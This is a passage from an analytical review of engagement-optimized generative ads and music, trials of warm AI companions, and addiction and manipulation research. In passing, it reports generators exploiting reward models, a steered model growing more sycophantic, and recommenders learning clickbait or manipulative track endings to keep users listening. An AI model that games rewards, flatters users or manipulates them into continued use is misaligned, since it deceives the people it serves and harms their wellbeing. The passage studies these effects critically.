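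If the minimum quality is 0.8 and λ₂ is 10, a video with a quality of 0.7 loses one point, while videos at 0.8 and 0.95 lose nothing. Once a video meets both standards, only a stronger response can increase its reward.

The formula's match term compares the video with the interests the system predicted, whether or not the viewer endorses them. If the system predicted that someone trying to quit gambling would click on a betting ad, a betting ad would count as a good match. The formula doesn't measure how much the viewer enjoyed the video or whether they were glad to have seen it.

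### Videos for an interest group

Kuaishou can predict a user's interests in about 100 milliseconds, but its agents need about three minutes to make a video. An agent pipeline that made one video at a time could finish 480 a day. Giving each of 400 million users one new video a day would take more than 800,000 such pipelines.

Kuaishou therefore stores the videos and reuses them. If a stored video matches both the content and style codes predicted for a user, the system shows it immediately. If only the content matches, the system shows that video and schedules a version in the missing style, giving priority to the styles that come up most often. If no stored video has the right content, the system shows the nearest match and adds the missing codes to its production queue.

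The user whose predicted interests trigger a new video therefore sees something else at that moment. Later, the system can show the new video to anyone with the same predicted codes. Although the system predicts each user's interests individually, it makes each video for an interest that many people may share. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many people see each video.

This arrangement also limits how closely the system can adapt to one person. Kuaishou retrains its prediction model continuously on clicks, watch time and purchases, but updates the script writer and video agents only periodically. The system cannot yet change a video while someone is watching it or generate the next one from that person's reaction. Cheng and colleagues plan to make generation fast enough to happen in real time.

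### What the revenue test found

In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Kuaishou's advertising platform, the full system earned 1.87% more ad revenue than a strong existing recommender. Using the new codes to recommend existing videos raised revenue by 0.90%, and adding the script writer, the video agents and the reward training raised it by a further 0.96%. Personalized video generation therefore appears to account for only about half of the gain, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain directly to it.

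The paper does not report the test's duration or a margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable a difference of about 1% is. The test also compared whole systems, so it cannot show whether tailoring the videos mattered or whether a larger supply of well-made ads would have earned as much.

The researchers also asked 20 people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, to compare videos without knowing which system had made each one. The judges preferred the agents' videos in 52.9% of comparisons and those from an older production process in 34.4%. This suggests the agents make better ads, but the system had personalized the videos for other viewers.

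### Generated ads on TikTok and Facebook

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, September 2026) describes a ByteDance system for TikTok that learns what works for each product instead of each viewer. One stage chooses a strategy, such as editing an advertiser's existing video or generating new footage. Another writes detailed instructions for the video and editing software.

The researchers set aside some of TikTok's traffic to learn which ads people click. They made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random, which kept TikTok's usual ranking system from favoring some videos. Once each video had at least 1,000 views, they paired the one with the highest click rate with the one with the lowest. A month of this produced a million pairs for training a reward model.

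On new pairs of videos, the reward model identified the more successful one 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bu and colleagues suggest that its accuracy was limited partly because it was given no information about individual users. The generator is therefore trained to please an average viewer, and even an average viewer's response is hard to predict.

Ads with high click rates can also contain clickbait and visual defects, so the researchers trained a second reward model on expert quality standards. It agreed with human quality judgments 69.5% of the time but picked the ad with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so expert-defined quality barely predicted clicks among these ads. Bu and colleagues suggest that most of the videos were already good enough for other factors to matter more.

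When the researchers trained only for clicks, the click model rated the new videos above the original system's 61.0% of the time, and the quality model did so 51.7% of the time. Training for both lowered the first figure only slightly, to 60.5%, and raised the second to 55.9%. These figures come from the reward models that guided the training, so they may overstate the improvement. In a live test on the reserved traffic, the fully trained system had a 2.72% higher click rate than the version that had only learned by imitation.

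Meta tested a similar method on Facebook ad text in early 2024. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to rewrite advertisers' text to attract more clicks. The training data came from past ads that had run with several texts but the same image and audience. They penalized length because the model tended to write overly long texts.

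In a ten-week test, about 35,000 US advertisers received either this model or one trained to imitate good ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with the new model, or roughly two more clicks per thousand views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

The Facebook system's model learned once from old data, and advertisers decided which of its suggestions to use, so the system was not a closed loop. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into training, which would let the model discover new styles that attract clicks.

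### When clicks lead to clickbait

Kuaishou's push notifications recommend existing videos. In *HGenPush*, their developers Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that training on clicks alone fails to capture satisfaction and leads to clickbait. They do not measure how much clickbait it produced, so this is their diagnosis rather than an experimental finding.

Their solution is to score what users do after clicking. A video gains two points if the user watches it long enough, visits its creator's profile or lingers over the comments, and one point for each like, follow, share or comment. It loses two points if the user leaves quickly, five for a dislike and ten for a report. A video that a user watches and likes therefore scores 3, while a misleading one that the user abandons scores −2.

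Compared with training on clicks alone, this scoring increased the share of videos that people watched to the end by 0.90% and the rate at which they forwarded them by 7.57%. These changes suggest that fewer clicks ended in disappointment. But the score still measures engagement, so it gives two points when someone stays up late to finish a video and regrets it, and also gives two points when someone lingers over an argument in the comments.

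In incentive-sensitization theory, a notification is a cue that can trigger wanting. This system learns which notifications bring each person back to the app. The complete system increased the number of daily users by 0.181%, but the experiment did not test whether those people enjoyed their visits.

| System | Output | Main training signal | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou ads (Cheng and colleagues) | Videos for predicted interests | Clicks, purchases and predicted engagement | 1.87% more ad revenue |
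| TikTok ads (Bu and colleagues) | Videos for each product | Click rates and expert quality standards | 2.72% higher click rate |
| Facebook ads (Jiang and colleagues) | Alternative ad texts | Click rates | 6.7% higher click rate |
| Kuaishou notifications (Liang and colleagues) | Recommendations of existing videos | Clicks and behavior after the click | 0.181% more daily users |

The sizes of these gains are not comparable because each company measured its system against a different baseline.

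### What music generators learn from

Music companies also train generators on human preferences, but the training methods they have described teach the generators what people in general, or experts, consider good. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) describe a generator that produces songs up to five minutes long. They asked people to choose between songs and trained separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the request.

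They then trained the generator in two stages. In the first, it learned directly from the pairs of preferred and rejected songs, which mainly improved overall structure. In the second, it learned to raise the reward models' scores. This improved fine details, but the researchers acknowledge that a generator can exploit this kind of training more easily.

Their evaluation shows how much a result can depend on who built the scoring model. On Alibaba's own measure of musicality, WanSong scored 5.49 out of 10 and the latest version of Suno, a commercial competitor, scored 4.31. On the musicality scale of SongBench, an outside benchmark, they scored 6.17 and 5.99. The researchers argue that their measure is more reliable because it was trained on about 80,000 songs, compared with 11,000 for SongBench. But it may also reflect the tastes that guided WanSong's training.

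The Chinese company StepFun relied on experts to judge its generated songs. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, started with about 500 prompts, wrote four versions of each and generated four songs per version. Experts ranked each group of four songs, and the researchers kept the pair with the largest difference in preference. They used the resulting pairs, about 2,000 in total, to make the model more likely to generate songs like the preferred ones.

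The time it takes to judge songs helps explain why companies pool preferences. The experts had about 8,000 songs to judge, and at three minutes each, one listener would need 400 hours to hear them all. A personalized generator would have to learn from far fewer judgments, or from skips and repeats, which are plentiful but harder to interpret.

The open reward model *TuneJury* is also trained on pooled data. About 71% of its 17,554 training pairs come from a single crowdsourced collection, and the rest include votes from a public music comparison site and ratings by professional musicians. In one test, it ranked recordings of real music below the output of two AI generators, although human raters had put the real music first for musicality.

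Its developers also tested optimizing generators for the score. One generator's score rose, and its music became more like real recordings. The score of another generator, which had started higher, also rose, but its music became less like real recordings and matched the prompts slightly less well.

A third generator was repeatedly retrained on its own highest-scoring output. By the third round, its score had fallen below where it started, which shows that a closed loop can lower the score it is supposed to raise. No listeners rated the music from these runs, so the effect on enjoyment is unknown.

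### AI feeds and apps

Consumer products that offer AI-generated media do not necessarily tailor it to each person. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. A feed of AI videos can work like an ordinary recommender, choosing from videos that already exist. In July 2026, Meta launched Pocket, an app in which people create interactive "gizmos" by typing a prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Pocket creative app*).

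WanSong and StepAudio also start from lyrics or a written request, so the user chooses what to hear, such as a sad piano song. Kuaishou's system instead generates videos based on the user's predicted interests. Cheng and colleagues believe their system is the first to combine recommendation with personalized video generation on this scale.

A music company could build something similar from existing parts. Its recommender could predict the style a subscriber wants next, write the prompt, and send it to a generator, without the subscriber having to ask for anything. Storing songs for common tastes would keep costs down, as it does for Kuaishou, but each subscriber would hear music made for a group of similar listeners.

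### Whether recommenders favor shallow videos

Critics often argue that optimizing for engagement fills feeds with shallow content. Deng, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026), using about 150,000 short videos and a week of viewing by 10,000 people. A language model rated each video's depth from 0 (mainly entertains or provokes emotion) to 6 (builds a general framework). Its ratings were identical to human ratings 78% of the time.

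The researchers then tested 13 recommendation methods. Their results do not support their conclusion that the methods consistently prefer shallow videos. On a scale where 100 is the deepest possible, videos chosen at random from the full collection averaged 6.6, while those chosen by each method averaged slightly higher, between 6.7 and 7.6. In a smaller sample, eight methods scored higher than random selection, four scored lower and one scored the same.

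The study shows that the collection was shallow and that better predictions of what people watch did little to change this. It cannot show why the collection was shallow. Creators may have learned to make videos that an engagement-based feed promotes, but a test on a fixed collection cannot detect this. A generator trained on engagement would make the process more direct, since it would add new videos to the collection.

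Depth is also a poor measure of harm or pleasure. Dance, comedy and music were among the most common categories of low-rated videos, and a song that moves someone to tears could score 0. The language model rated videos using only captions, categories and transcripts, so it would miss depth in a melody or an image.

### Restrictions on existing feeds

Deng and colleagues note that Australia and the United Kingdom have restricted access to short-video platforms for people under 16, and that platforms limit teenagers' daily use. These measures control who can use the platforms and for how long, but they do not change what the feeds are optimized for.

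In August 2026, Meta reached an agreement with a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general. Meta's *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026) presents the agreement as an extension of the company's efforts to support teenagers and their parents, and calls on the two competitors to join it.

None of these steps is a finding that a particular design causes compulsion. Attorneys general can reach an agreement with a company without a court deciding whether their allegations are true, and lawmakers can restrict a product as a precaution. Deng and colleagues treat the restrictions as a sign that people widely acknowledge harm to young users. The restrictions are evidence of concern, but showing that a feature such as a personalized feed causes harm requires evidence about its effects on users. Whether legal bans on manipulation apply is a separate question, because a feed could be hard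 to stop using without deceiving anyone.

### What revenue and usage leave out

Bu and colleagues calculate the value that TikTok ads bring to advertisers as follows:

value = views × click rate × purchase rate × bid

The purchase rate is the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants, and the bid is what the advertiser offers to pay for that action. In the researchers' live test, value rose by 9.61%. The increases in the click and purchase rates account for only about 5.4%, and the researchers attribute the rest to larger improvements in ads with higher bids. Revenue can therefore rise faster than people's responses, and neither increase measures whether buyers were pleased with what they bought.

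People may click because they are interested, curious or misled. Facebook's two extra clicks per thousand views might have come from people who found something useful or from people who closed the page in disappointment. Purchases are better evidence because buyers spend money, but people also regret purchases. Returns, complaints and later ratings would help distinguish satisfied users from disappointed ones.

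Usage figures, too, show that an app attracts people, but not whether they enjoy it or, like Ben, keep searching for something better. Meta's Muse app, for example, passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*).

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a million subscribers each listen for an hour a day, and a new generator causes 1% of them to listen for two hours while the rest stay the same. Average listening rises by only 36 seconds a day, even though 10,000 people have doubled their use. Some of them may be delighted and others may be losing sleep, and the company would have to ask them to find out which.

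## Randomized trials and field experiments on compulsion

Researchers can test whether people would rather use a product less by randomly assigning them to different versions of it, or by paying some of them to cut back. The experiments closest to personalized music used AI companions and social media, and they partly test the claim that personalized generative media will become "digital heroin".

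### The "digital heroin" argument

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, argues that generators will soon respond to a person's reactions within seconds, whereas a human creator needs hours or weeks. The system could then personalize its output while the person is still watching or listening. Companies that profit from engagement would have a reason to tune the output for compulsive use, which would most harm vulnerable people, such as adolescents.

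Khraishi and colleagues want governments to regulate these systems much as they control addictive substances, with particular attention to minors. Their proposals include an official label for "Designated Addictive Systems", audits, age-based protections and deliberate friction in app design. They also ask machine learning researchers to write design guidelines and work with public health experts.

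Palmieri, Joralemon and colleagues (2026) cite this warning in *Digital Addiction Is A Public Health Problem* while considering what public health law could do. In Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari describes a similar fear that instant personalized entertainment could damage some people's ability to relate to others. He adds that definitions of addiction usually require both a recurring behavior and negative consequences. Generated media could plausibly produce the recurring behavior, but showing negative consequences requires separate evidence.

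Khraishi and colleagues' comparison of generators with heroin is a prediction based on neuroscience and clinical observations of social media use. Even if all their premises are true, a fast, personalized system might simply be enjoyable, and people might stop when they have had enough.

### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

The most relevant trial is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They set out to vary how strongly an AI tries to befriend its user, as a drug trial varies the dose. They first identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, that made the model act like a companion: it joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have lived through things and showed a personal interest in the user.

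Adding this pattern to the model's activity made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. The researchers created five versions, with doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The version at 0 was the ordinary model, and the coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship.

The first trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions of the AI. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. In a separate random split, half had an AI that could use summaries of their earlier conversations. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

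The main analysis compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All outcomes in the table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points | Lead shrank |
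| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Lead grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Compared at the end only |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged, as they do in incentive-sensitization theory. The warm AI lost much of its advantage in appeal, while people became sadder about each week's end and more inclined to seek AI companions. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later, so repeated exposure seems to matter.

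The warm versions of the AI were nearly as engaging after a month of daily use as they had been at the start. Their lead over the cold versions shrank from 11 points to 4, but their own ratings fell by only 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest of the change came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a television series has ended without ever having struggled to turn it off. The researchers measured sadness by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". It rose in every condition, by an average of 1.9 points a week. The faster rise with the warm versions came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

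The researchers tested behavior once, at the end, by letting participants either finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and moderately warm AI produced the highest rate. But the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

The researchers could not observe compulsion itself because they set the schedule and paid participants to keep to it. Participants could not stay up talking until two in the morning, or try to quit and fail. A trial of compulsion would have to let people decide when to start and stop.

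### Effects on wellbeing

After four weeks, the warm AI had no discernible effect on people's emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against a large average harm or benefit, at least over a month of short conversations.

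The warm AI improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold AI, but this benefit faded over the month. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who debated policy had improved and those who discussed emotional topics had not changed. That comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that emotional conversations mostly failed to improve people's emotional health rather than harming it.

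Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use might do harm by displacing sleep, exercise or time with friends. Sessions of five to ten minutes displace very little, so their trial is a weak test of this. They also studied the general population, and an average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few people.

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and sadness about the end of the week rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but became less sad. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but became sadder, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

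They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one additional person develops this profile. Their figures imply rates of roughly 25% with a warm AI and 21% with a cold one, so most people who showed the profile with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The method counts any decline in liking and any increase in sadness, however small. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotions with a warm AI and people who debated policy with a cold one, with one additional case for every 11 people. Discussing emotions with a warm AI is closer to how people use companion apps.

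### A moderate dose had the most appeal

Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5. People found the warmest version less appealing and were less attached to it, whereas a higher dose of a drug would be expected to create more dependence. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

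A peak at a moderate dose limits how much warmth is useful to a company, but it does little to protect users, because a system that maximized engagement would try different doses and settle near the peak. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model behaved like their own model at a dose of 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer. Developers may therefore be approaching the most attractive dose without aiming for it.

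Increasing the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In a separate test, its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so some of the warm AI's appeal may have come from flattery. A music generator has fewer ways to flatter its listener, though it could write flattering lyrics.

### Why the result on memory does not settle personalization

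Giving the AI access to earlier conversations made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. People did notice the memory, and their average rating of whether the AI seemed to remember them was 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the personalization premise, that knowing more about someone makes a system harder to resist. It also bears on a US bill that, according to the Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, would treat the use of personal information from previous conversations as an addictive design feature, along with avatars and typing bubbles. Memory did not increase the AI's appeal in this trial, though lawmakers may have good privacy reasons to restrict it.

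However, the AI in this trial remembered people without optimizing for them. Another language model summarized each person's conversations, and the researchers added the summaries to the AI's instructions. This gave the AI more facts to mention, but it did not learn from the person's ratings or adjust its replies to raise them. The trial also assigned each person a dose of warmth at random and kept it fixed for the month. If Ana would most enjoy a dose of 0 and Ben a dose of 1, an optimizing system would move each of them to their preferred dose.

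The warm versions may also have obscured the effect of memory, because people thought these versions were more personalized even when they had no memory. Listeners in Mao and colleagues' study preferred albums based on their own profiles, which is some evidence that tailoring makes music more appealing. The trial of companions therefore does not show whether a generator that adapts to each person's responses would cause compulsion.

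The trial also leaves open the premise about speed. A chatbot already reacts to its user within seconds, and a month of use did not produce dramatic effects. But all five versions were equally fast, so the trial could not measure the effect of speed.

### How much social media use people would rather avoid

Economists can look for compulsion without asking people whether they are addicted. They define addiction by two features: habit formation, in which using something now increases later use, and self-control problems, in which people plan to use less and then fail to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested for both in a randomized experiment, and a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes the experiment in more detail.

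In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers offered some of them $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a reduction of 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used them for 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, about a fifth of the original reduction.

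To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Someone with perfect self-control would not need these limits. Of the group that could set them, 89% did so, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

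Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes out of about 155 a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the reduction that the limits achieved, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. There are reasons to expect such a gap. People can set loose limits, and the participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps.

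The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The group paid to cut down improved only slightly in wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations on a combined measure, mainly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. In a 2025 experiment that Allcott and colleagues cite, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related measure. In another recent experiment they cite, digital wellness courses reduced signs of addiction in college students.

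People can also overuse something they value. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost Americans about $20.3 billion a year in lost welfare. But they cite estimates that individual platforms give their users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment has other limitations. Participants joined through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own. It also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms.

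### Whether engagement incentives cause the overuse

Khraishi and colleagues assume that companies that seek engagement will produce compulsion. Allcott and colleagues did not vary people's feeds, so their experiment cannot show how much of the 48 minutes came from personalization or from a company's efforts to increase use.

Morgan and Ackerman argue in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* that chatbots already use praise and quick responses to hold users' attention. They distinguish conditioning, which fades once the rewards stop, from addiction, which continues despite harm. They also suggest that people doing creative work with an AI are especially easy to influence because they share unfinished ideas and want feedback. This could apply to someone writing songs with a generator, but the paper only proposes studies of the idea.

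To find out whether a feature is harmful, researchers would need to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both kinds increase use, so Allcott and colleagues suggest considering what people would choose in advance. People would keep an engaging feature and avoid an addictive one. A music service could ask a listener at noon whether the next track should start automatically after eleven at night. If the listener says no, but keeps listening whenever it does start, automatic play is working against the listener's own plans.

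The experiment also tested friction, one of the remedies that Khraishi and colleagues propose. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are still analyzing these differences with other researchers. They expect that if temptation passes quickly, even a short wait will help people choose what they would have wanted in advance.

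The same reasoning somewhat supports the worry about speed, because a generator that responds instantly leaves no pause for temptation to pass. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same generated music and adding a two-minute wait between tracks for one of them. If the group that waited listened less and was glad of it, speed would be part of the problem.

### Products that people wish did not exist

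People may also use something they dislike because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*. In an experiment, they asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honesty, they told the students that they might receive a real offer based on their answers.

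TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $24 to have all the participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate together. Instagram users wanted $47 to deactivate by themselves and would have paid $6 for everyone to deactivate. A company that looked only at how much users wanted for deactivating by themselves would conclude that they valued the product highly.

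The share of users in a trap depends on how researchers measure it. In the payment task, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on having TikTok on their campus, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% in the payment task and 57% in the survey. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison.

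The researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone from their social circle why they still used it. The most common main reason was a fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave. Fewer mentioned addiction.

This mechanism would be weak for music generated for one person. Ana's friends cannot exclude her for missing a song that only Ben has heard. Allcott and colleagues similarly suggest that AI-generated content may make a platform's value depend less on how many others use it. A trap could still develop if people shared their generated songs or if a service built a social feed around them. Otherwise, we can infer little about private listening from these results.

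### Vulnerable users

The premise that some people are more vulnerable has the most support, but little of it comes from trials. *Quantifying the Engagement Trap* (Lex, 2026) compared the experiences of 302 short-video users with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both groups considered the recommendations relevant, but users with ADHD reported more regret, emotional distress and "time blindness", or losing track of time.

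Because the comparison was not randomized and people with ADHD may lose track of time during many activities, it cannot show how much the recommender contributed. A trial could randomly assign people in both groups to either a personalized feed or an ordinary one. If personalization caused the problem, regret should rise more among people with ADHD who received the personalized feed.

There is even less experimental evidence about adolescents, who are central to the "digital heroin" argument. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, with an average age of 34, and found similar effects among those under 30. Kirk and colleagues also studied only adults. Allcott and colleagues think that younger people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems. That is a reason for caution, but neither study tested it in adolescents.

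### The dispute over the word "addiction"

People disagree about digital heroin partly because they disagree about what counts as addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not recognize social media addiction. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* describes a consensus that "addiction" should apply only to use that causes significant distress and impairs a person's life, so many hours of use would not be enough on their own.

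The economists' definition is much broader than the clinical one because it includes anyone who forms a habit and uses slightly more than planned. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, not that 31% of people have a disorder. Someone who watches videos for ten minutes longer than intended adds to that figure but would not meet a clinical definition.

Estimates of how many people have problematic internet use vary widely. Palmieri and colleagues cite 210 million people worldwide, or about 2.5% of the population. *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on research in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that puts it at over 10%, or more than 800 million people. That study's broader definition, which includes gambling, spending and gaming as well as social media, may explain some of the difference.

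The same argument now extends to generative AI. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026) argues that there is strong evidence that it has addictive properties, citing emotional dependence on companions and the loss of real friends, but acknowledges that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use". The think tank ITIF advises policymakers concerned with children's use of chatbots not to "perpetuate" the addiction narrative.

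The choice of word has practical consequences. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. Most policy proposals on social media addiction do not cover AI services, according to *Brainrot* (2026). If lawmakers extend them to AI services, a definition based on hours of use could include people who happily listen to music all day. A definition based on distress and failed attempts to stop would be harder to apply, but closer to what people fear.

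### Problematic music listening

A survey of tango dancers shows how easily a questionnaire can classify enthusiasm as addiction. *Argentine tango* (Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney, 2013) applied three standards to the same 1,129 dancers. It classified 45.1% as dependent on tango by the criteria in an earlier edition of the psychiatric manual, 6.9% by a stricter set of criteria, and 35.9% by the dancers' own ratings of how addicted they were. A survey of devoted music listeners would probably have the same problem.

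Researchers have only begun to measure compulsive listening. Mosk (2014), in *An Analysis of Music Listening Behavior as it Relates to Addiction*, proposed that some people are susceptible to a "music listening addiction", on the grounds that music and addictive drugs have overlapping effects on brain chemistry. He noted that there was no standard way to measure its symptoms. The chemical overlap is weak evidence, because food and friendship also engage the brain's reward systems.

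Hamakawa (2022), in *Music and Addiction The development of Music Addiction Scale (MAS)*, developed a 28-item questionnaire because earlier studies had covered only specific musical behaviors. The questionnaire is meant to detect both potential addiction and high engagement. These need separate scores because a happy enthusiast could otherwise be mistaken for someone who cannot stop.

A more common questionnaire, the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale, measures a different problem. According to *Music's Dual Role in Emotion Regulation*, five items cover healthy uses, such as improving one's mood, and eight cover unhealthy ones, such as dwelling on bad feelings through repeated listening, avoiding problems, or ending up sadder or angrier. People rate each item from "never" to "always".

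Alluri (2022) used this scale in an online survey of 318 people to test whether personality, empathy and the kinds of reward people get from music predict harmful listening. Earlier research had linked such listening to depression. These links do not show whether the music worsens people's mood or whether people who already feel bad choose to listen this way.

The scale is useful for judging a music generator because it detects harm that engagement measures would miss. Someone who feels worse after half an hour of sad songs could score higher than someone who listens happily for eight hours. But the scale has no direct question about whether people have tried to stop and failed. Researchers also still lack a reliable estimate of how many people listen to music compulsively, so they have no baseline for judging whether generators make it more common.

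### Why music may be easier to stop than video

Music may create less compulsion than short videos or AI companions. Listeners tire of a piece when they hear it repeatedly, as they did in Gold and colleagues' experiment. They also often listen while doing something else. Someone who plays music for an hour can still finish their work, so they would have less reason to regret the time than if they had spent it watching videos. An AI companion might also tell a user that it misses them, which a song doesn't do.

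Sleep is a common example of music accompanying another activity. *The art of sleep* reports a general population survey in which 29% of people had used music to help them sleep within the past year, and a Canadian study found 25.2%. People with insomnia were more likely to do so, and for them nightly listening may be relief from a problem they already had.

*Music Listening and Homeostatic Regulation* considers the analogy between listening and addictive behavior possible, but says music does not clearly meet all the criteria. It is mainly concerned with overstimulation from very loud music, as at concerts and dance clubs, where some people also take drugs. An optimizer that adjusts melodies for someone wearing headphones at home would not recreate those conditions.

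The case for music being safer has two weaknesses. First, a generator can replace each song before listeners tire of it, and nobody knows how quickly they would tire of the whole supply. Second, people can listen to music when they cannot watch a video, such as while walking or working. Each hour may do less harm, but there could be many more hours.

Music can also strengthen a compulsion to do something else. PsyPost describes a study in which researchers interviewed 41 people about the role of music in maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so elaborate and prolonged that it disrupts a person's life. Interviews can't establish how common this is or whether music causes it, but they identify a risk that a survey of "music addiction" could miss. A generator trained to keep such a person listening might learn to prolong the fantasies.

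The methods from the social media experiments would also work for music. Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they did too much or too little of 13 activities, which included watching television and playing video games but not listening to music. Researchers could ask the same question about music, then pay some listeners to cut back and offer others a daily limit. If hardly anyone set a limit, and listening returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped, there would be little sign that ordinary streaming is compulsive. Repeating the experiment with a personalized generator would show whether listening to generated music is more compulsive.

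## Models, simulations and legal tests of manipulation

Unlike compulsion, which shows in how people use a product, manipulation depends on how the product influences them. Philosophers have proposed several tests of manipulation, and these give different results for music.

### Four tests of manipulation

Four cases help to compare the tests. Joseph Haydn wrote a sudden loud chord into the quiet slow movement of his "Surprise" Symphony. A slot machine plays a winning jingle when a player who bet a dollar gets back 20 cents. A generator built to keep Ben, the subscriber who keeps pressing "next", in the app ends every track on an unresolved harmony because he rarely closes the app while one is playing. Another generator, built to please him, composes songs like those he rates highly.

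On one view, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) adds that by "covertly" they mean that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Haydn's listeners don't know when the chord will come, but they can easily tell that he meant to startle them. A gambler who takes the jingle for a win overlooks a loss of 80 cents. Ben can hear that the harmony is unresolved, but he is unlikely to work out that the service chose it to stop him from leaving.

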